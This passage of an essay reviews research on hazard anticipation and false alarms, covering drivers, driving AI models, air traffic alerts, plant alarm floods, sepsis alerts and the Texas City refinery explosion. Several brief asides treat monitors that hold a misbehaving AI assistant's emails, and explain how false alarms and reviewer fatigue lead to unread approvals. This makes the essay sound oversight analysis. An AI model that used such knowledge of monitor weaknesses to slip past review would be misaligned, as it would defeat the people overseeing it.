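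Yahoodik summarises a simulator study with 16 risky scenes. Drivers aged 60 to 74 recognised the risk in 66.2% of scenes, compared with 50.3% for drivers aged 19 to 29 and 35.1% for drivers aged 16 and 17 with less than six months' experience.

A glance is imperfect evidence of anticipation. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) stress that people often fail to notice what they are looking at. Many crashes at junctions happen because a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle, fails to register it and pulls out. Drivers can also pick up movement at the edge of their vision without turning their eyes to it, so the lack of a glance does not prove that they missed something.

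Drivers who notice a hazard may still be slow to respond. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many video studies found that young novices spot hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers. Other studies found that novices then take longer to respond, and that people respond faster to hazards they rate as riskier. Experience may therefore partly teach drivers how seriously to take signs that novices also notice. In terms of the threshold rule, the novice would have the same evidence but underestimate p or L.

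#### Acting before the event

In two simulator experiments, Stahl (2015) measured drivers' actions rather than where they looked. Novice and experienced drivers faced familiar kinds of traffic situation that lead to a conflict, and Stahl looked for control actions they took before the conflict began. For example, if a car in the next lane is rapidly catching up with a slow lorry, it will probably pull out, and a driver who realises this can make room before it does. Experienced drivers took more of these early actions in both experiments, according to He (2018). But the participants had nothing to do except drive, and He, DeGuzman and Donmez note that distracted drivers spend less time looking at the cues.

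An early action in this sense is not necessarily cautious. He and Donmez (2020) use a definition from Stahl's work, which is about positioning a vehicle efficiently for a likely change in traffic. A driver who expects the car to pull out could slow down to let it in or speed up to get past first, and both count as anticipation. These experiments therefore show that experience improves drivers' foresight, but they don't show that drivers use it to lower the risk.

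Other researchers choose scenes that make caution easier to recognise. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* used only scenes in which a driver could foresee trouble from about 50 metres away, which is 3.6 seconds of travel at 50 km/h. It counted early braking or lifting off the accelerator as a sign that the driver had foreseen it.

People may stop anticipating when the car does some of the driving. He (2020) tested dashboard displays in simulated automated vehicles. Drivers anticipated less with a display that reported on the automation, possibly because they relied on the car too much. A second display added information about the surrounding traffic, which presumably helped drivers to foresee conflicts. Reliance on the automation may also matter more than whether drivers look at the cues (He, 2020). This is a problem for any plan to have a person supervise a machine, because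 reassurance about the machine can reduce the supervisor's attention.

#### When an early response is too weak

Early action does not always prevent the harm. *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study in which 24 people from the Honda Research Institute drove past a parked van or truck. A practice run had shown them that pedestrians could walk out from behind parked vehicles, and in the test a pedestrian did so 30% of the time. On one-way roads the drivers began to steer away about 36 to 40 metres before the vehicle. On two-way roads, where steering away could take them towards oncoming traffic, they waited until they were 13 to 16 metres away. All but one of the drivers hit the hidden pedestrian at least once.

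The exception may just have been lucky. A person who drove each of the eight versions of the scene once would have had about a 6% chance of never meeting a pedestrian, so we would expect one or two such people among 24.

The drivers knew about the danger, and the chance of harm was far higher than on a real street, but their response did little to prevent it. In the threshold rule's notation, p was high and r, the share of the harm that the response averts, was low. The simulator may have made the task harder than real driving, since people had only one practice run to get used to its steering wheel. Still, moving half a metre sideways helps little if the car is going too fast to stop.

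### Whether anticipation prevents crashes

Crash reports suggest that young drivers often fail to look. Yahoodik cites an analysis of 2,128 non-fatal crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. Failing to search ahead, to the side or behind contributed to 42.7% of them, and failures of attention to 23%. Alcohol accounted for only 2.4% and high speed for 0.7%. These figures have no comparison group, because crash reports leave out the times a teenager failed to check a junction and didn't crash. Hindsight bias may also inflate the figures.

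A second approach compares people's scores on hazard perception tests with their crash histories. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving in light of defensive behavior* describes hazard perception as the only driving skill that researchers have consistently linked to crashes. Ventsislavova and Crundall more cautiously write that the skill is "often related to lower crash risk". Crundall lists several studies in which these tests did not even distinguish between groups expected to differ, such as novice and experienced drivers.

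Even a reliable link between anticipation scores and crashes would not show that better anticipation prevents crashes. People who score well may also be more careful, more practised or less likely to drive late at night, and any of these could explain why they crash less. An insurer could still use the link to predict which drivers are likely to crash. To find out whether better anticipation would make the same driver safer, researchers have to change how well people anticipate and then count the crashes.

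#### The Californian trial

One trial in California did this with a computer course called Risk Awareness and Perception Training, or RAPT. The course first shows the trainee an overhead view of a road scene, with an explanation of what could be hidden where. The trainee then goes through a series of photographs taken from the driver's position and clicks on the places to watch. Anyone who misses a place gets feedback and has to try again before moving on.

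Earlier studies found that RAPT makes young drivers more likely to look at target zones, both in simulators and on real roads, and that the benefit lasts at least six months. Yahoodik tested whether distraction would cancel this benefit. Forty-one drivers aged 18 to 21 took either RAPT or a placebo course, then drove through simulated scenes with their eyes tracked. The trained drivers looked for hidden hazards in more of the scenes, even when a pedestrian appeared elsewhere at the same moment and could have distracted them.

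The Californian researchers enrolled more than 2,000 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test. Some took RAPT and others took a control course, and the researchers followed their crash records for a year. Yahoodik reports that young men who took RAPT had a crash rate 23.7% lower than those who did not. The researchers saw no such effect in young women.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. If drivers were assigned to the courses at random, the two groups should have been equally careful and practised, apart from chance differences. The evidence also comes from real crashes rather than a simulator. The result for men still needs some caution, because splitting a trial by sex gives two chances of finding a benefit. A clear effect in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ, which would take a direct comparison. The figure for men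 overstates the course's benefit for new drivers in general. If women had half of the crashes and gained nothing, the overall reduction would be about 12%.

The course changes where people look in simulators and on test drives, and the trial found that it may reduce crashes in young men. It is a reasonable guess that the change in where they look explains any reduction in crashes, but nobody tracked these drivers' eyes during their first year on the road. The course might also have worked by reminding teenagers that driving is dangerous, which may have led them to slow down.

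Researchers have since adapted RAPT for British roads. The National Road Safety Conference's *How to expect the unexpected* describes a version in which trainees view the scenes in a headset. The evaluation used a driving simulator, which can show a change in driving but not in crashes.

### Automated vehicles

Some early work on machine anticipation tried to predict what the car's own driver was about to do. Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015), in *Car that Knows Before You Do*, recorded ten drivers over 1,180 miles with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. Their system combined the driver's head movements with speed, position and street maps, and it predicted turns and lane changes about 3.5 seconds ahead, with precision and recall of about 80%. A person stepping out from behind a parked van is far rarer than a turn or lane change, so a system that predicted it with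 the same recall and false-positive rate would have much lower precision.

Recent systems try to infer hazards before they are visible. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 523 driving scenes in which a visible precursor pointed to a hidden hazard. They marked when the precursor appeared in each scene, when the hazard came into view, and when the collision or near-collision happened. The median time to collision was about 2.9 seconds from when the precursor appeared, compared with 1.5 seconds from when the hazard became visible.

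We can estimate how much the extra time reduces speed at impact. Assume that a driver takes one second to respond to anything, brakes gently at 2 m/s² for a precursor, and brakes hard at 7 m/s² for a visible hazard. A driver who waits for the hazard brakes hard for half a second before impact and slows by about 13 km/h. A driver who responds to the precursor has already braked gently for 1.4 seconds when the hard braking starts, which takes off another 10 km/h, for a total of about 23 km/h.

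#### A chain of reasoning from precursor to response

Liu and colleagues trained vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to work through each scene in five steps. The model receives five frames covering two seconds, all from before the hazard is visible. It then:

1. describes the scene
2. identifies the precursor and explains why it is unusual
3. names the danger that the precursor suggests
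4. suggests in ordinary language how to drive
5. gives a command that an automated vehicle could use, such as slowing down while keeping to the lane.

In one example, the brake lights of a black SUV ahead on a highway come on for no obvious reason. The original model found nothing unusual and recommended keeping the same speed. After training, it inferred that the SUV's driver might have seen an obstacle and recommended slowing down.

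Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the largest model of one family, which has 8 billion parameters. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Identifying the danger | Avoiding unsupported dangers | Recommending an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.359 | 0.043 | 0.595 |
| Driving data and complete answers | 0.376 | 0.098 | 0.721 |
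| The same, plus separate practice on each step | 0.389 | 0.261 | 0.807 |

The recommended actions improved greatly. Identification of the danger hardly changed, and with only about 80 test scenes, a gain of 0.03 could easily be chance. Training on each step reduced the number of invented dangers, but a score of 0.261 means the model still made many claims that the scene did not support. About 81% of the poor answers the researchers examined gave a road user the wrong position or movement.

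The training also cannot solve a timing problem. On a data-centre processor, this model took 2.35 seconds to write out its reasoning. In the median scene the hazard came into view 1.63 seconds after the precursor, so the advice to slow down would usually arrive when the obstacle was already visible. Leaving out the reasoning saved only a third of a second. A model half the size took 1.49 seconds, which is just fast enough for the median scene. It may be better to plan the car's path without waiting for the text. In a further test, the researchers fed the model's internal activity directly into a small path-planning program, and the training improved those plans too.

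#### Reactive and anticipatory avoidance

Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, use a publicly shared video to explain the difference between reacting and anticipating. A scooter rider ahead of an automated vehicle drifts towards the kerb, loses balance and falls into the road. The vehicle swerves into the next lane and misses the rider. Nguyen and colleagues call this effective but reactive, because the fall triggered the swerve. An attentive human driver might have noticed the drift, slowed down and left more room, and would then have needed no swerve. (They are judging from the video alone and make no claim about what the vehicle's software had registered.)

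Their benchmark consists mostly of simulated scenes in which the danger lies in how people relate to one another. A child running away from a parent moves much like a child running towards one, but the first is more likely to end up in the road. Each of the 15 scene types has a severity rating, and the ratings form a simple scale of responses. A child running off calls for slowing immediately or changing path, an unsteady cyclist for closer attention, and an abandoned bag only for awareness.

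None of the 11 detection methods tested did well. Given one abnormal frame and one normal frame, the best method ranked the abnormal one higher 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two methods that look for departures from normal footage did so only about 38% of the time.

They also tested a small vision-language model, with 4 billion parameters, on 220 abnormal frames and 80 normal ones. It answered yes every time they asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous or unusual. Its recall and false-positive rate were therefore both 100%, which shows why recall alone cannot establish that a system anticipates anything. When they asked what the car should do, its answers mentioned a problem in 64% of the abnormal frames and 81% of the normal ones. Because the model is so small, these results are weak evidence about the much larger models now available.

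The benchmark does not fully reward anticipation either. Nguyen and colleagues label every frame normal until the situation is unambiguously abnormal, so if a detector flagged a child's first hesitant step away from a parent, the benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

They also cite a Waymo recall from June 2026 as evidence that automated vehicles need a warning system for unfamiliar situations. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in which its vehicles missed signs closing a ramp and drove into freeway construction zones. The recall supports their wider argument about rare situations, but it is weak evidence about precursors, because the signs already prohibited entry and a vehicle could have obeyed them without forecasting anything.

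### Needless braking

A vehicle that slows for every possible danger will often slow unnecessarily. Brake lights ahead may mean an obstacle, a red traffic light or just a driver keeping a normal distance. Liu and colleagues deduct points for unnecessary braking, and their trained model improved on this measure too. But they kept only scenes in which a precursor led to a real hazard, so we can't tell from their main results how often the model would brake for lights that didn't signal a hazard, which we would need to know to calculate its precision.

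Their path-planning test gives some indirect evidence. Training raised the car's collision-avoidance score from 92.9 to 94.4 and its route-progress score from 63.6 to 66.8, so the car did not become safer simply by driving more timidly. But other road users in the test don't react to the car, so braking sharply for no reason would not cause a rear-end collision.

To measure needless braking properly, researchers need harmless scenes that look almost the same as dangerous ones. *SENSE-VAD* pairs each simulated danger with a matching harmless scene, such as a child walking calmly beside a parent or a dog on its lead. A system that brakes in both scenes may be reacting only to the presence of a child or dog. A fair test would also need many more harmless scenes than dangerous ones, as on a real road.

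The cost of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. If a car passing a parked van at 50 km/h slows to 40 for the last 50 metres, this adds about a second to the trip, which is worth around half a cent if the driver's time is worth $20 an hour. If hitting a pedestrian causes a loss of $1 million and slowing averts half of it, slowing is justified under the threshold rule when the chance of somebody stepping out is above roughly one in 100 million.

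Now suppose the car brakes hard instead, and that one time in 10,000 another car hits it from behind and does $10,000 of damage. Each hard stop then costs a dollar on average. Even if it averted just as much harm, the threshold would rise to one in 500,000, which is 200 times higher. On a fast road with traffic close behind, a rear-end collision would be more likely and more serious, so the threshold would be higher still. A sign too weak to justify an emergency stop can therefore still justify lifting off the accelerator. These amounts are invented, but the gap between the two responses is so large that this conclusion does not depend on them.

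### Why slowing down is a favourable case

A small reduction in speed can prevent a great deal of harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the driver takes one second to react, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 50 km/h is still doing about 22 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian, while one travelling at 40 km/h stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian.

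If nobody steps out, the driver speeds up again and has lost a second. Someone who slowed for thirty parked vans on one trip would arrive about half a minute late. Slowing also gives the driver more time to look behind the van before reaching it, and so better evidence of whether anyone is there. Pausing before deciding on a shutdown had the same advantage in the earlier example of the office assistant, but the driver gets it without stopping the car.

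The driver also does not need to know what the danger is, because a child, a cyclist and an opening car door all become less dangerous at a lower speed. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. On crossings and junctions with a blocked view, training lowered their model's score for identifying the danger from 0.406 to 0.291 but raised its score for recommending an action from 0.559 to 0.754. Slowing down was often good advice even when the model misidentified the danger. The scores include scenes from the training data, so they overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

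Slowing can be risky in some places. A car that slows while joining a motorway may create the conflict its driver wanted to avoid. But on a street with parked vans, slowing delays the driver by a second, is immediately reversible, and protects against dangers the driver has not thought of. Few responses to a misbehaving AI agent have all three advantages. Holding an unsent email comes close, but blocking one tool protects only against harms that need that tool.

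## What false alarms cost

A driver who slows for a parked van with nobody behind it loses only about a second. Most false alarms are more disruptive. Suppose a monitor holds the office assistant's email because it might contain customer records, and the email turns out to be clean. The user's work stops until somebody releases the message, and a reviewer spends a few minutes reading it. After twenty clean emails, the reviewer may start approving them unread, as people may do with a coding agent's approval prompts, and could then miss one that does contain customer records.

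The interrupted work and the reviewer's time both belong in c, the cost of responding, and a company can measure them by timing them. The failure to respond to later true alarms is harder to measure because it happens in a different case, perhaps months later. It can also be by far the largest of the three costs. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* mentions a trawler off the coast of Scotland whose crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. The boat flooded in April 2016 and three fishermen drowned.

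Designers deliberately accept many false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. The threshold rule often supports this choice for a single alarm, since a large L justifies acting on a small p, but the rule assumes that somebody will act on the alarm.

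### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People respond less to alarms that are often false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none.

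Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell a true alarm from a false one. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student answers a random quarter of all alarms, the student misses three-quarters of the true ones and makes the right choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for ignoring every alarm. If missing a true alarm does enough harm, the student should answer every alarm. Under the threshold rule, the student answers either all of the alarms or none, because alarms that look alike have the same probability p of being true.

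Matching also affects which monitor works best. If people answer alarms at a rate equal to their precision, the share of harmful runs that get a response is recall multiplied by precision. The monitor in our earlier example had 90% recall and 44% precision, so people would respond to about 40% of the harmful runs. A stricter monitor with 70% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate would have about 80% precision at the same base rate of 8%. People would then respond to about 56% of the harmful runs, even though the stricter monitor misses three times as many. If people answered every alarm, the more sensitive monitor would be better, because they would respond to 90% of the harmful runs rather than 70%.

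#### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) directly compared the two kinds of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a key when the needle left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

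Eight students had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times, so its precision was 56%. The last eight had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average response time | Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) |
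|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Students with the false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose alarm missed some failures but never sounded falsely. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, along with 35% of the false ones. The reported rates imply that the students whose alarm missed failures found about 96% of all failures, mostly by watching the gauge themselves. In this experiment, the false alarms mainly slowed responses and led to mistaken key presses, and hardly any extra failures went unnoticed.

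The false alarms also seem to have disrupted the joystick task while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the part of each trial before anything had happened. It averaged 243 with false alarms, 182 with misses, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The students with false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because it never missed a failure, but they evidently kept looking. As one explanation, Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more to convince people that the whole system is unreliable, because people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss.

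They conclude that false alarms hurt operators' performance more than misses. This doesn't settle which error a designer should prefer, because a late key press harmed nobody in the experiment and half of all trials contained a failure. If a miss can kill someone, a designer may reasonably accept slower operators in exchange for fewer misses. The sizes of the differences are also uncertain, because each group had only eight students.

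### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft may be about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, almost exactly the same share as in the joystick experiment. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

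A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common. With data from only five centres, the study could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect, but it found nothing like the fourfold slowdown seen in the laboratory.

#### Being able to check

The best explanation is probably that controllers can check an alert against their radar display. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested the effect of checking in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. They had to decide whether to send each container back without being able to inspect it. The alarm always flagged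 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between the five groups of students, so the proportion of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%.

By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% of them were true, and almost all alarms when 70% or 90% were true. The share of a detector's alarms that are true depends on how common the hazard is, so people may answer a detector where the hazard is common and ignore the same detector where it is rare. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered only some, and three answered nearly all.

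Manzey and colleagues then let students check alarms against the underlying data, though checking took time away from another task. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The effort a check took did not affect the benefit, but adding another task to the students' workload did.

The payments in the first experiment also encouraged students to ignore alarms. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a student whose alarm was usually false earned the most points by ignoring it, and got more of the other task done. Ignoring the alarm was sensible under these rules, but students might have acted differently if a missed fault could have blown up the plant.

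Dixon's students could also check their alarm, but checking slowed them down because the gauge was hard to read and the joystick needed constant attention. A controller who has already seen two aircraft converging doesn't need to check the alert. The controllers' behaviour fits this explanation, since they complied less with alerts about conflicts that were difficult to visualise.

Checking also changes how our two monitors compare. If reviewers can read the draft email and accept 93% of true alarms, as Dixon's students did, they will respond to about 84% of harmful runs with the sensitive monitor and 65% with the strict one. The sensitive monitor is then clearly better, as long as reviewers have time to read the drafts.

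#### Being able to see why

People also treat false alarms differently when they understand them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator with different collision warning systems. In two of the systems, only 5 of 17 warnings (29%) were right. One system's needless warnings had a visible trigger, such as another car parking, while the other's came at random. The random warnings reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while the understandable ones fostered both, so precision alone can't predict how people will respond.

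A false conflict alert usually concerns two real aircraft that are fairly close together, so a controller can probably see what triggered it and may be right to ignore it. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisance alerts. A high rate of unanswered alerts is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect unless researchers separate true alerts from false ones, as Wickens and colleagues did.

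Laboratory results also vary. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings about road hazards whether the system's reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Operators in refineries and power stations can usually check an alarm against other instruments, but only if alarms arrive slowly enough. The usual limits come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (4th edition, 2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on earlier editions of both, gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console. The reasoning is that an operator needs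 about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading return to normal before handling another.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with actual rates:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
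| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Spending ten minutes on each of 1,500 alarms a day would take 250 hours, so operators at those plants cannot have given most alarms that much time. Priority labels would not have helped much either, because 35% of 1,500 is still 525 high-priority alarms a day. At the recommended rates, an operator gets about seven.

An alarm flood is a period when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, the target is for a plant to spend less than 1% of its time in alarm floods, and true alarms count as well as false ones. If one pump fails, dozens of temperatures and pressures may leave their normal ranges and set off more alarms than the operator can deal with, all of them correct. A system that gives no false alarms can therefore still be unusable.

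The usual example is the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Staff faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before it, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, finds that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process.

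HSE also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down, so we can't tell whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. But five hours is a long lead time, and a shutdown at almost any point in it might have averted most of the harm. Lead time helps little if the people receiving the alarms can't work out what to do. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

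### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a finding that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many American hospitals therefore use software that looks for early signs. Epic, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but several independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. Epic released a revised version in 2022, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

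*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's original and updated versions on 227,091 patient visits to four US health systems. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 7% to 14% for the original and 13% to 26% for the updated version. The updated version was more precise at every health system, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics or tests suggesting that they suspected sepsis.

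These precision figures count each patient once. Staff may get several alerts about the same patient, and many come too early to help anyone recognise sepsis that day. If we count every score separately, and count an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston. The sepsis model raised 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions over an eight-hour horizon.

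Their figures imply that the model flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, of whom about 8 developed sepsis. If a nurse spent five minutes on each flagged patient, the checks would take just under five hours a day. That seems little time to spend on finding eight cases of a deadly illness, if the alert finds them sooner than the staff would have.

If false alarms make staff slower to respond, that could do more harm than taking up nurses' time. In an older experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but much more slowly when only 25% were. Most of the precisions for Epic's new model are 25% or lower. Hospital staff can examine the patient, which should protect them against the cry-wolf effect, but they tend to be busy, so the protection is weaker. The model in Boston ran silently, so Tuttle and colleagues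 could not observe how staff would react to its alarms.

#### Do prompt answers save lives?

A hospital might test whether its alerts help by comparing patients whose alerts staff answered promptly with patients whose alerts they answered late. This comparison can show a benefit even if the alerts don't help.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger alerts, and answering promptly has no effect on whether any of them dies. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of dying. The others have several illnesses at once, which makes the sepsis harder to recognise, and their risk is 20%. Staff promptly answer 80% of the alerts for the typical patients and 40% for the others. Of the 600 patients whose alerts are answered promptly, 80 die (13.3%). Of the other 400, 70 die (17.5%). This comparison makes prompt answers falsely appear to reduce mortality by about four percentage points.

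Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but a doctor's bedside impression often isn't recorded. The bias can also go the other way. If staff hurry to the sickest patients, prompt responses will look useless or even harmful when they are saving lives. The figure of 4% per hour of delay has the same weakness to the extent that it comes from comparing patients whom doctors chose to treat at different times.

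A better test would show alerts to staff in randomly chosen wards and run the model silently in the rest. The comparison should include every patient in both groups of wards, whether or not anyone responded to the alert.

### Making alarms worth answering

Process plants commonly grade alarms by urgency. The recommended split is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority, and the high grade loses its value once a third of alarms are rated high. The IChemE Safety Centre advises a full review of the alarm list when the split is far from the recommended one, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make things worse. This advice rests on engineering experience, and trials comparing graded with ungraded alarms would be stronger evidence.

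Another option is to show a probability with each alarm. Suppose there are 100 alarms, of which 20 are true. If they all look the same, a reviewer with time to check 50 will find about 10 of the true ones. If half are labelled 38% and half 2%, and the labels are accurate, the reviewer can check the 50 labelled 38% and find 19. Stating only the average precision would help much less. Manzey and colleagues gave their students a table showing exactly how often the alarm was right and wrong, and many still answered some alarms and ignored others that looked identical.

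The probabilities must also be accurate where people use them. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A score of 30 would have set off an alert in only two of the four systems, so the raw score could mislead a doctor who moved between systems.

#### Grouping repeated alarms

Grouping repeated alarms works well when the repeats add no new information. A faulty sensor's reading may move in and out of its alarm range many times an hour, and fixing or filtering a few such sensors can remove a large part of a plant's alarms with little effort. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with these sensors.

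Sepsis alerts are different because the patient's condition changes between them. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. Without muting, the model ranked a patient who would soon develop sepsis above one who would not 62% of the time. With muting, this fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which mutes a later, correct one.

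The damage may be smaller than the simulation suggests, since a nurse who examined the patient after the first alert might keep a closer watch even without further alerts. Allowing a sharp rise in the score to trigger a new alert while alerts are silenced could avoid some of the loss.

#### A cheap first check

The remaining option is to have software check each alarm before it reaches a person. In the Boston data, the model flagged about 4,480 patients over eleven weeks, and 650 of them developed sepsis. Suppose a second automatic check were as accurate as the one we imagined for the office assistant, keeping 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Staff would get alerts for about 970 patients instead of 4,480, and 60% of the alerts would be right instead of 14.5%. But they would get no alert for 65 of the patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged.

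The gain from a second check depends on how independent its errors are of the first check's, so a new blood test would help more than a second look at the same records. But the typical true alert in Boston came only two hours before sepsis, so waiting an hour for the result would use up half of that time.

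## What industrial accident records show about precursors

The sepsis alerts in Boston typically gave staff about two hours to act, but warning signs can build up for years before a refinery explosion. At refineries, the main problem is more often that people see the same sign many times without harm and stop treating it as a warning, and seldom that they have too little time to act.

### Injury counts and explosion risk

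Process safety is the branch of engineering concerned with preventing fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases. Ordinary workplace safety deals with smaller, more frequent accidents, such as falls. A refinery's injury rate can improve while its risk of an explosion grows, because hard hats and handrails don't stop a tank from overflowing. Managers are still tempted to judge a refinery's safety by its injury rate, because minor injuries are common and explosions are rare.

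An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces the warnings back more than ten years. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive, but that rate excluded deaths, and three people died there in 2004. Leaks and other losses of containment also rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

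BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. In terms of the threshold rule, they lowered their estimate of p based on the injury rate, which had little to do with explosions.

### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

The explosion began in a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. Under the start-up procedure, operators were to fill only about the bottom two metres. The level gauge was no use above about 2.7 metres, so nobody could readily tell how much liquid the tower held beyond that point.

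On the day of the explosion, operators restarting the unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, some of which were as close as 37 metres to the drum.

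CSB examined the computer records of this start-up and the 18 before it:

| What happened | Start-ups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| The level rose above the gauge's range | 15 |
| The level stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| The pressure exceeded its alarm setting | 14 |
| Level and pressure both stayed within their limits | 1 |

The operators had a reason to overfill the tower. They knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated it, but they didn't know that too much was dangerous. BP investigated none of the 18 earlier start-ups. It had a computer program for reporting equipment that went outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature, and the program contained no upper limit for this tower's level.

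Eight serious incidents involving the stack's drum between 1994 and 2004 were also warnings. Two led to fires, and six produced vapour clouds near the ground that could have exploded if ignited. In different passages, CSB's report gives the number of these incidents that BP and the previous owner, Amoco, investigated as zero, two and three. A flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been safer than an open stack. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to one, but the company chose a cheaper option.

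### How a deviation becomes routine

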